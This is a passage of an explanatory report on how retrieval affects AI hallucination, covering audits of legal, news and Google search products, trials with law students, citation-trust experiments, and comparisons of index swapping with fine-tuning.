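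This does not make Qwen's figure of 28.4 points correct. If rewriting had fixed every answer and Qwen had still flagged 74% of sound ones, its rate would have fallen from 93.6% to 74.4%, a drop of about 19 points. The measured drop was larger, so Qwen must have flagged sound answers less often after repair. One likely reason is that repaired answers are shorter. Another is that Qwen-2.5-32B was also the verifier that chose which claims to repair, so the system had already removed the claims this model was most likely to reject. The gains were smaller when measured by the two judges from other model families.

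These were open models with a generic prompt, and other judges do much better. HalluHard's judge agreed with people on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. But a judge can agree with people often and still raise many false alarms. Cheng and colleagues checked the judge for another part of their leaderboard, which covers questions about images. It caught 78% of the answers in which people had found a contradiction, but only 63% of the answers it flagged had one. Vectara's detector flagged only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's summaries, so it cannot have raised many false alarms on them, but that rate doesn't show how many errors it missed.

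If people have labelled enough similar answers to estimate s and f, the true rate follows from the formula:

r = (j − f) / (s − f)

A fairly good judge that flags 90% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones might give an error rate of 30% without documents and 20% with them, so retrieval appears to remove a third of the errors. The formula gives true rates of 25% and 12.5%, which means retrieval removes half.

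The correction assumes that s and f are the same for both designs, but they may differ. A judge could be more lenient towards an answer with links, or could find its mistakes more easily because the sources are at hand. The direction of a two- or three-point gap between designs is therefore unreliable unless people have checked a sample of the answers from each. Large gaps, such as the one between GPT-5-thinking with and without search on SimpleQA, don't have this problem.

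## Audits of deployed legal, news and search products

A law firm that subscribes to an AI research tool does not choose the tool's index, retriever, model or hidden instructions, and usually cannot find out what they are. Researchers audit such a product by entering questions as a customer would and grading the answers, which gives an error rate for the product as sold. That rate doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because vendors rarely sell a version without search and few auditors put the same questions to a comparable model without documents.

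### Legal research tools in 2024

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) audited three legal research products whose makers had told lawyers that retrieval largely stopped AI from inventing law. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' AI-Assisted Research, on Westlaw, search large databases of cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

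The researchers wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before the evaluation, so they could not later select questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy were about law that differs between courts or had recently changed, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The tests ran from March to May 2024.

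People with legal training graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not apply or did not support the claim. An answer was incomplete if it declined to answer, did not address the question or gave correct information without a citation, and accurate if it was correct and properly sourced. A fourth evaluator, working only from the written rules, graded a sample of 48 answers and gave the same label as the first three evaluators in 85% of cases.

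The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers and gives hallucinations as a share of the rest.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI's hallucination rate was not higher mainly because it often failed to answer, which is unsurprising given its small corpus. Nearly half of its direct, sourced answers were wrong or badly sourced.

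Magesh and colleagues also put the questions to GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, without documents. It hallucinated more often than any of the three products. This is some evidence that retrieval helped, especially as Westlaw's tool also appears to use GPT-4, but retrieval was not the only difference. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which encourages guessing, while the vendors may have told their products to decline when unsure. GPT-4 also had to cite from memory, a handicap shared by the models without search in HalluHard, which reuses some of these legal questions. Part of the products' advantage also came from answering less often. When only direct answers are counted, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

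### The vendors' objections

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and granted it only after the researchers had released their first results. Those results therefore covered just one of the company's two tools, the one that draws on the small Practical Law database. It would be fair to object that the early results showed Thomson Reuters at its worst, but the researchers point out that the company markets the database for general legal research across all major practice areas.

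LexisNexis released a second generation of its product after the tests and said that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The disagreement is mostly about what "hallucination-free" means. If a citation qualifies whenever its link leads to a real document, LexisNexis may have been close to keeping its promise. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could then link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, in every answer and still pass. Their definition is more useful to a lawyer, who needs a cited case both to exist and to support the argument.

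They also consider the objection that their questions were harder than those lawyers normally ask. They accept that their figures do not estimate the average error rate in legal practice, which only the vendors have the data to calculate. They aimed to test whether retrieval had eliminated hallucinations, and difficult questions are appropriate for that purpose. A firm using Lexis+ AI for routine queries should therefore not expect 17% of the answers to be wrong. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) adds that readers should treat the results with caution because the products tested appear to be older versions.

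### Where one legal answer went wrong

In one example, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The answer named *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 case from a federal court in Virginia. The citation was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that the case exists.

The first failure was in the search, which returned its nearest match even though nothing in the database could answer the question. Magesh and colleagues think it returned this case because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words.

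The generator then made the search error worse by attributing the case to Wilgarten. It had a document about a different judge and could have replied that it had found no opinions by him. Its answer also described the plaintiff's attempt to appeal "Judge Ellis's decision", which suggests that somebody else wrote the opinion. Judge Brinkema wrote it, and Judge Ellis had made an earlier decision in the case. The opinion was not notable either, since the court never published it and other cases have cited it only once. A better search would have prevented this answer by returning nothing, and a model that abstained after a bad search would also have prevented it.

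In other answers, the search found the right text but the model misstated it. Westlaw's tool, for example, confused a party to a case with the court. It said that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in things they made in the online game *Second Life*, but the passage it cited says only that the defendant, the company behind the game, had announced that it would recognise those rights.

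The researchers classified the likely causes of every hallucination by comparing the answers with the lists of retrieved documents. Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%. Westlaw's tool hallucinated twice as often, so these percentages make its search look much better than it was. As a share of all questions, poor search contributed to errors in about 8% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 7% of Westlaw's, and reasoning errors affected about 5% and 20%. The two products therefore had similar trouble with search, and misreading the retrieved text accounts for most of the difference in their hallucination rates. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219, which left more room for mistakes. The classification involves some guesswork, since the researchers could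 not see which passages of each document reached the model.

The tools also relied on law that no longer applies. Courts overrule earlier decisions, but the old text stays in the database and may match a question perfectly. Lexis+ AI cited *People v. Lopez* for a rule on searching cars that *Lopez* had overturned. Westlaw attaches a red flag to cases that are no longer good law, and its tool sometimes stated a rule from such a case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system writes the text first, then adds citations and leaves out the flagged cases. If so, the safeguard removes the citation but leaves the false statement, and the lawyer loses the easiest way to catch the error.

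### Later legal comparisons

*VLAIR* (2025), published in October by the testing company Vals AI, compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers, which the earlier audit did not include. All of them answered the same 200 questions about US law, of the kinds that come up in private practice. Half of each score depended on accuracy, which required a correct answer with no incorrect elements.

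All four AI products scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). With 200 questions, gaps that small could easily be due to chance. In a press release on Business Wire, Alexi reported its own accuracy as 80%, compared with 71% for the lawyers. All the products did worse on questions involving several jurisdictions, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*.

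Lawyers doing the research by hand got more than one question in four wrong, so a tool that gets one in five wrong is not necessarily unusable. The lawyers' mistakes may be of a different kind, though, such as missing a recent case rather than inventing a holding.

The 65% accuracy of Lexis+ AI in 2024 and the 80% accuracy of Alexi in 2025 are not directly comparable, so the higher figure is not evidence of progress. The questions were different, and Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as accurate only if it was correct and had valid sources, whereas Vals AI scored accuracy as a separate criterion. The results also provide little evidence about the value of a legal database. ChatGPT scored nearly the same as the specialist products, but it can search the web, so this is not a comparison of retrieval with memory.

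The Vals results leave out the companies that dominate the market, which is the main criticism in Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published. If vendors can withdraw, bad results are more likely than good ones to go unpublished, and the published scores will be higher than those of a typical product. Magesh and colleagues avoided this problem by testing products without needing vendors to approve the results, though they still needed access to the products.

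### News assistants

News is harder to retrieve than settled facts, because the answer may be only hours old and publishers may block AI companies' software from reading their articles. In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight products excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The products were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and its paid version, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and a test version of Grok 3. The researchers used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for 200 questions per product and 1,600 in total.

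The researchers checked by hand whether each answer gave the right article, publisher and address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reported that the products answered more than 60% of the questions incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Unlike the other products, Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more answers right than the cheaper ones but also more wrong, because they declined less.

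Many publishers had blocked one or more of the products' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for an index, which may explain some of the failures. A product that couldn't find the right article should have said so. But the *San Francisco Chronicle* permits OpenAI's crawler and its owner has a content deal with OpenAI, and ChatGPT still identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and gave no web address for it. Grok 3 often made up plausible web addresses, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages.

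These rates do not measure how often chatbots misinform people about the news. Few users paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from, and a product that fails at this might still summarise the same article correctly. The comparison with ordinary search also favours Google, because the researchers chose only excerpts whose source appeared in its top three results.

In a larger study, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised 22 broadcasters in 18 countries to test the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. They used questions that people had actually put to news organisations. Each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions in its own language and added a request to use its own reporting where possible. Its journalists then rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of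 opinion from fact, and editorial comment not in the source. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports results for 2,709 answers.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. Missing context or a lack of links could count as an issue, so this widely quoted figure is not the share of answers that were false. The closest figure to a factual error rate is the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems, which include altered quotations. Gemini did poorly mostly because of its sourcing. When Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it presented a satirical radio segment as a serious source and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information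 in the answer.

The journalists had an interest in the outcome, because their employers compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how the assistants use their work. They also judged how the assistants treated their own organisations' reporting, and an editor may find a "significant issue" where a reader would not. Neither point casts much doubt on the large differences between assistants, because the same people judged all four.

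The results by question are perhaps more useful than the totals. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll rises for weeks, and a search finds the earlier figures along with the latest.

The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that broadcasters added. That is 0.5%, down from 3% in a BBC study published that February. In answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two studies. Some of that drop may have come from the organisers revising the questions for an international audience.

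### Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI Overviews, which are short generated answers with links, above its ordinary search results. More than two billion people see them, most without having chosen to use a chatbot. One test in 2026 checked whether the answers were true, and another that year checked whether the linked pages supported them.

The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times* by entering 4,326 SimpleQA questions into Google. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October, with Gemini 2, and 91% in February, with Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not support rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all answers that were both correct and supported by the links fell from about 54% to 40%,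 which made the links less useful for finding mistakes.

A Google spokesperson told The Deep View, for *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), that the study had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark with known errors and did not reflect what people search for. The benchmark, SimpleQA, does contain faulty reference answers, but they could account for at most a third of the 9% error rate. The complaint about the grader matters more for the figures on links, because grading those means judging whether a page supports a claim. Few people search for the obscure facts in SimpleQA, so the error rate for everyday searches could well be lower.

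TechBriefly's *Google's AI search overviews contain one in 10 inaccuracies* (2026) reports that, in Google's own testing, Gemini 3 gave false information 28% of the time without Google Search. Compared with Oumi's figure of 9%, this would mean that search removes about two-thirds of the errors. The two figures come from different testers and perhaps different questions, so they are much better evidence that search reduces errors than of the size of the reduction.

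In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested whether the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews supported the overviews' claims. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 searches from Google's public list of trending queries. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches (7,583) and 65% of those phrased as questions. Software split the overviews into 98,020 claims, and a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each claim with the text of the cited pages.

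It found that 11.0% of the claims lacked support. Petrova (2026) reported this figure as "one in nine" in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, an article for the news site PsyPost. Most of these claims, 7.0% of the total, were missing from the cited pages. For example, one overview listed AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival, which none of its sources mentioned. For another 1.4%, the sources disagreed with each other. The remaining 2.7% contradicted a cited source. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its sources the spacecraft would only loop around it.

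The 11% is a rate of unsupported claims, not factual errors, and it may be too high. The researchers did not collect the text of pages on social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the links. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather overviews also inflated the rate. They gave live figures that had changed by the time the software saved the cited pages, so more than half of the claims in the climate category failed. Removing that small category would lower the overall rate by only about one percentage point.

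Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 judge verdicts they checked, and the other two were too lenient. But the sample included only 20 claims that the judge had marked as missing from the sources. All 20 of those verdicts were correct, but with so small a sample, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%. The reviewers also read the same saved text as the judge, so they could not detect support on a page that the software had failed to collect.

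The two tests' results differ mostly because they count different units. In Oumi's test, 56% of correct answers were unsupported, while in the second test, 11% of individual claims were. Overviews in the second test made 13 claims on average, and 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's figure. Audits like these don't show whether readers notice unsupported claims.

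Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility and found that overviews cited more credible sites than the ordinary first page of results did. But the credibility of an overview's sources had almost no correlation with whether they supported its claims. Google could therefore restrict overviews to excellent websites and still have much the same problem with unsupported claims. It seems to have more control over when overviews appear. Google says it shows them only when it has high confidence in their quality, and support was highest for health, at 95% of claims. These rates exclude searches where Google chose not to show an overview, a form of abstention that users don't see.

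Other search products have done much worse on similar measures. *AI-generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors* describes an audit called DeepTRACE, in which Pranav Narayanan Venkit of Salesforce and his colleagues put 303 questions to popular AI search tools. The cited sources failed to support between a quarter and nearly half of the claims, and 97.5% of those in one "deep research" tool's long reports. A rate that high may be due as much to how the tool attaches links as to fabricated claims.

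### Repeating an audit

The products change faster than researchers can publish. The journal version of the legal audit appeared in April 2025, about a year after most of the tests, and by then LexisNexis had released its second generation. Lexis+ AI's answers had also changed noticeably during the study. Google's overviews moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between Oumi's two rounds of testing, and Google had launched Gemini 3.5 by July 2026.

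Old results are therefore a poor guide to a product's current error rate. Buyers also can't safely assume steady improvement, since the links in Google's overviews became less useful as the answers became more accurate. They would be better off repeating the test on the version for sale, possibly more than once, because the same question can produce different answers. The Tow Center entered each excerpt only once per product and warns that another run would probably give different outputs. TechBriefly reports that Google sometimes shows different overviews for the same search seconds apart.

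When an audit is repeated with published questions, the score can rise without any general improvement, because the vendor may have fixed the particular answers that the audit found wrong or a new model may have seen the questions in training. Magesh and colleagues kept a random half of their questions private for this reason. If a later version of Lexis+ AI did much better on the published half than on the private half, that would suggest that some of its improvement was specific to the published questions.

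## Trials with professionals and readers

An audit grades a product's answers before anyone has used them. A lawyer might notice that a cited case is irrelevant and leave it out, or might trust the answer and never find the case that mattered. To learn whether retrieval leads to better finished work, researchers have to randomly assign people different tools and grade what they hand in.

### A randomised trial with law students

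*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial of a retrieval-based legal tool. Law students worked with Vincent AI, o1-preview or no AI. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them, while o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, had no retrieval. Neither vendor funded the trial, though both gave the students free access.

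According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, 127 upper-level students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan took part in the trial in October 2024. Each completed six assignments, two with each tool and two without AI, so differences in ability between students should largely cancel out. The assignments resembled a junior lawyer's work: an email to a client, a memo for a partner, an analysis of a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a non-disclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate cases, and a letter about whether a non-compete clause was enforceable. The students were trained in the tools beforehand, and the graders did not know which tool a student had used.

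The table lists effects relative to work without AI, as reported in LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

| Effect | Vincent AI (retrieval) | o1-preview (no retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments with higher overall quality | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Quality gain on those assignments | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Assignments finished faster | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
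| Time saved on those assignments | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |

Vincent AI and o1-preview both improved the memo, the complaint analysis and the motion. Vincent AI also improved the client email, and o1-preview improved the letter. Neither improved the non-disclosure agreement. Most of the gains were in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments.

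The accuracy results were weaker. Vincent AI did not raise accuracy much on any assignment and lowered it on one. The only clear improvement came from o1-preview on the complaint analysis, where students had to focus on a single document supplied with the assignment. A model without a search tool can do well if the user already has the right document.

The preprint of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports productivity gains of about 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. These figures can't reflect time savings alone, since finishing a task in 37% less time means only about 59% more work per hour. They are a poor guide to how many hours a firm would save.

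### Hallucinations in the finished work

The researchers found three hallucinations in work done with Vincent AI, four in work done without AI and 11 in work done with o1-preview. If every student finished every assignment, each condition had 254 pieces of work, so the rates were roughly 1, 2 and 4 hallucinations per 100 pieces.

vLex, which makes Vincent AI, announced in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its product hallucinated less than the students did, but three hallucinations with Vincent AI against four without AI can't support that. With counts this small, the true rate with Vincent AI could be anywhere from about a tenth of the rate without AI to four times as high. The gap between the two tools is better evidence, but if they were equally prone to hallucinate, chance would still produce a split as uneven as 11 to three about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker still if several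 of the 11 hallucinations came from the same student.

The preprint concluded that retrieval "does indeed reduce hallucinations", in a passage that vLex quotes. The abstract of the published version says only that Vincent AI "avoids introducing more hallucinations", which is closer to what the results support.

These rates are all far below those in the audit by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucinations in 17% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 33% of those from Westlaw's tool. One reason may be that the students could remove errors before handing in their work. The trial also seems to have defined hallucinations more narrowly. Law360 describes them as made-up facts, whereas Magesh and colleagues also counted real cases that did not support the claim. A misread case in a student's memo would probably have lowered its accuracy score instead, and Vincent AI did not improve those scores.

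### What else differed between the tools

Vincent AI and o1-preview differed in more than retrieval. Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts suited to the task and to the student's uploaded documents, while students using o1-preview had to write their own. And o1-preview plans its response before writing it, which probably explains much of its advantage in legal analysis. Because the trial compared whole products, the effect of retrieval alone could be larger or smaller than the gap between them.

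In an earlier trial, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*) assigned law students to work with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 made them much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. The later trial found clear gains in quality from o1-preview, which had no retrieval. The assignments differed, but a better model seems able to raise quality by itself, so some or even most of Vincent AI's benefit may have come from something other than its legal database.

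A cleaner trial would give everyone the same model and prompts, and turn the database on for only half of them. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining retrieval with a reasoning model could bring even larger gains. That is plausible, and LawSites quotes them as saying that legal products already combine the two, but no group in the trial used both together.

The students rated o1-preview as more helpful for speed and Vincent AI as more helpful for quality, roughly the reverse of the measured results. A law firm that chose between the tools by surveying its staff could easily pick the wrong one for its needs.

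### When everyone has the right documents

A trial published in April 2026 tested how people work when they already have the right sources. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, describes the design. About 100 law students at Minnesota had 75 minutes to write a memo explaining a legal rule from five supplied sources, some with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the others without AI. The Gemini group wrote better memos and finished faster.

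In a closed-book test of six questions, the Gemini group did no worse than the other students, although the researchers had expected them to understand the law less well afterwards. They also did better on a second memo, which everyone wrote without AI, applying the rule to new facts. The students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the Gemini group may have benefited from better notes rather than better understanding.

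Everyone then had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini, and many of the memos got slightly worse. The American Arbitration Association interviewed Schwarcz, one of the researchers, in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*. A summary in that piece suggests that stronger writers sometimes lost precision because they were tired, rushed or too ready to defer to the AI.

Readers who never see the sources may learn less. Research by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun reached the conclusion stated in the title of PsyPost's report, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. The law students had the original sources as well as the AI's help, which might explain why their comprehension did not suffer.

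### AI answers against ordinary search

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested whether people notice when an AI answer is wrong. In spring 2023 they asked 90 American crowd workers to choose five times between two cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group used an ordinary search engine. The other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which had no retrieval and showed no links, so the experiment compares answers from model memory with retrieval done by people.

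The AI group took 1.6 minutes per choice on average, against 3.4 minutes for the search group. The groups were about equally accurate on the first four choices, at 95% and 92%. The fifth choice involved a Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Accuracy on that choice was 93% with ordinary search but 47% with the AI tool.

The records of what each person asked show that wrong information from the AI tool caused the fall. Of the 51 people who used it, the 24 who received correct information all chose correctly, and the 27 who received wrong information all chose wrongly. None of those 27 went back to ask about a single car or measurement. The two groups gave their tools nearly identical reliability ratings, so the people misled by the AI tool apparently didn't realize it.

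In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, the tool marked measurements in red when the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult choice, 26% of people were right without any marking, 53% with red marks, and 58% when the tool also marked high-probability figures in green. People who saw a red figure often asked again. The test was unusually favourable because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult choice. A second query was therefore likely to produce the right answer, which isn't guaranteed in a real product.

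These models are very old, and a current model with search would be much less likely to get a car's cargo space wrong. Readers' behavior when a fluent answer is wrong may have changed less. If people accept whatever the tool gives them, their decisions will be as accurate as the tool, and any reduction in its errors from retrieval will reduce theirs by the same amount.

### Links and trust

Retrieval is also supposed to help readers by showing them sources. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested the effect of citations separately from that of retrieval. In March 2024, 303 people recruited online each asked ten questions of their own choosing. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, answered from memory, and software then added zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were the top Google results for the answer's text. Others got unrelated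 citations taken from other people's questions.

People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust on average, but less than relevant ones did.

Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and 58% of the people who saw citations never checked any. These figures overstate how much they verified, because a "check" only meant holding the mouse over a number to see a web address, without having to read the page.

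Checking a random citation seems to have removed the unearned trust it gave an answer. People who checked one gave the answer an average trust rating of 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant. However, people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check its citation, so checking didn't necessarily cause the lower rating.

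A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some people saw the answers with links, and others saw the same text without them. Links raised trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend, especially among people without a college degree.

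Li and Aral also report that it made no difference whether the links were valid. In the version with faulty links, however, they replaced only one reference per answer in seven of the nine answers. They left the other two answers unchanged because Google's original references in them were already hallucinated. The result shows that readers failed to notice one bad link among several, but not that wholly invented references are as convincing as real ones.

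People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw plain AI text. Colour-coding the text by certainty lowered trust, unlike the links, even when some passages were marked green for high certainty. Similar marks improved decisions in the car experiment, but there they flagged an actual error. Li and Aral measured trust, and a drop in trust helps readers only if the answer is wrong.

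In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) report a usability study of Perplexity, Bing Copilot and You Chat with 21 participants. A group that small can reveal what frustrates people about an answer engine, but it can't give a reliable estimate of how often they catch its mistakes.

### Does a link make errors cheap to check?

Companies that sell retrieval argue that it makes errors easy to find even when it does not prevent them. Clio, which now sells Vincent, makes this case well in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work*. A lawyer can often check a claim in seconds by following a link to the case, instead of searching for support from scratch as with an answer from memory. The trial with law students offers some support, since those using Vincent AI saved time and handed in work with few hallucinations. Both results include the effect of any checking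 the students did.

A link helps only if someone opens it. If readers checked a tenth of all claims at random and caught every error among them, 90% of the errors would still get through. Sceptical readers may do better by picking out the worst claims. But in many of the errors that remain after retrieval, as in HalluHard, the model misreports a real source, and these errors are the least likely to arouse suspicion.

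Those errors also take longer than a few seconds to check. Clio itself says that retrieval shifts the risk from invented authorities to real ones that the answer mischaracterises. Google's AI Overviews averaged 13 claims each in the audit by Xu and colleagues, so checking one would take more than four minutes even at 20 seconds a claim, and few people would use an overview if they had to do that. Schwarcz writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026) that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers.

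Links could even do harm if they reassure people who never open them. None of these experiments shows whether this happens, because none compared the decisions people made from the same faulty answer with and without links. The studies of links measured trust, and the one that measured decisions used a tool without links.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to professionals. The participants were law students or members of the public paid a few dollars, not practising lawyers or clinicians, who know more and have much more to lose. Having more to lose does not guarantee that people check, though. According to Clio, a database kept by Damien Charlotin listed more than 1,700 court decisions worldwide involving AI-hallucinated material by July 2026. Some of these cases involved people representing themselves, but a growing number involved practising lawyers. Where the AI had invented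 a case, looking up the citation would have exposed the error, even without a link.

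## Experiments on adding new facts: retraining, editing or changing the index

When a fact changes, an operator can update the documents a model reads or the weights it answers from. Lewis and colleagues tested updating the documents, the simpler option, in the paper that introduced RAG.

### Swapping the index

One experiment used two indexes, built from copies of Wikipedia from December 2016 and December 2018, and a list of 82 world leaders whose positions changed hands between those dates. The same model answered questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index.

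| Index | Named the 2016 leader | Named the 2018 leader |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Changing the index moved the model's answers two years forward or back with almost no loss of accuracy, since the gap between 70% and 68% amounts to fewer than two leaders. The model needed no further training because it had already learned to match questions with passages and to write answers from them, and neither skill depends on the year. The document encoder had also stayed fixed during training, so it could turn another year's articles into embeddings that the question encoder could already search.

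With the 2018 index, the model still named the 2016 leader for about ten of the positions. Some of these names may have come from the 2018 articles, which also mention former leaders, and some may have come from the model's weights. The experiment can't separate these causes.

The test was also easier than most real updates. Lewis and colleagues replaced the whole encyclopedia, so the outdated articles disappeared. A news archive keeps its February report on Balcázar when the July report on Fujimori arrives. Similar documents lower accuracy, as Seekr found with Treasury statements. The generator also had only 400 million weights, so it probably stored fewer facts that could contradict the new text than a current model does.

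### Training on the new documents

The main alternative is to train the model on the new text. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, compared this with retrieval on three small open models. They call their method fine-tuning, but it is better known as continued pretraining, because the models were trained to predict the next token in raw text.

The new text came from Wikipedia articles about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from passages in these articles, and 910 remained after the researchers checked them by hand. Random guessing would get 25% of them right.

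| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Training on the articles | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Training on the articles, with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Training with paraphrases, plus retrieval | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Training on the articles alone hardly helped two of the models and lowered Llama 2's accuracy to below chance. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage improved the results, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that a model has to be trained on a new fact in many forms before it can use it. Memorising a sentence is different from learning the fact in it, since earlier research had found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer that "B is A".

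Retrieval did far better than training, and it worked best with the original models. Scores were 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points lower when a trained model generated the answers. However, GPT-4 wrote every question from a passage that was also in the index, which made the search unusually easy. On five older subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, retrieval still beat training in 28 of 30 comparisons, but usually by much less.

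### Damage to facts the model already knew

Llama 2's fall below chance suggests that training on new facts can do harm. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this harm in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked the model each question with ten different prompts and sampled many answers. If none was correct, they labelled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on question-answer pairs with different proportions of known and unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

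The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy fell as it learned them. When every training example was unknown, test accuracy was 37.5% at the best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 passes through the examples, by which time the model had memorised them all. On test facts that the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Long training on partly known facts did almost no harm.

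A simple formula fits most of the results:

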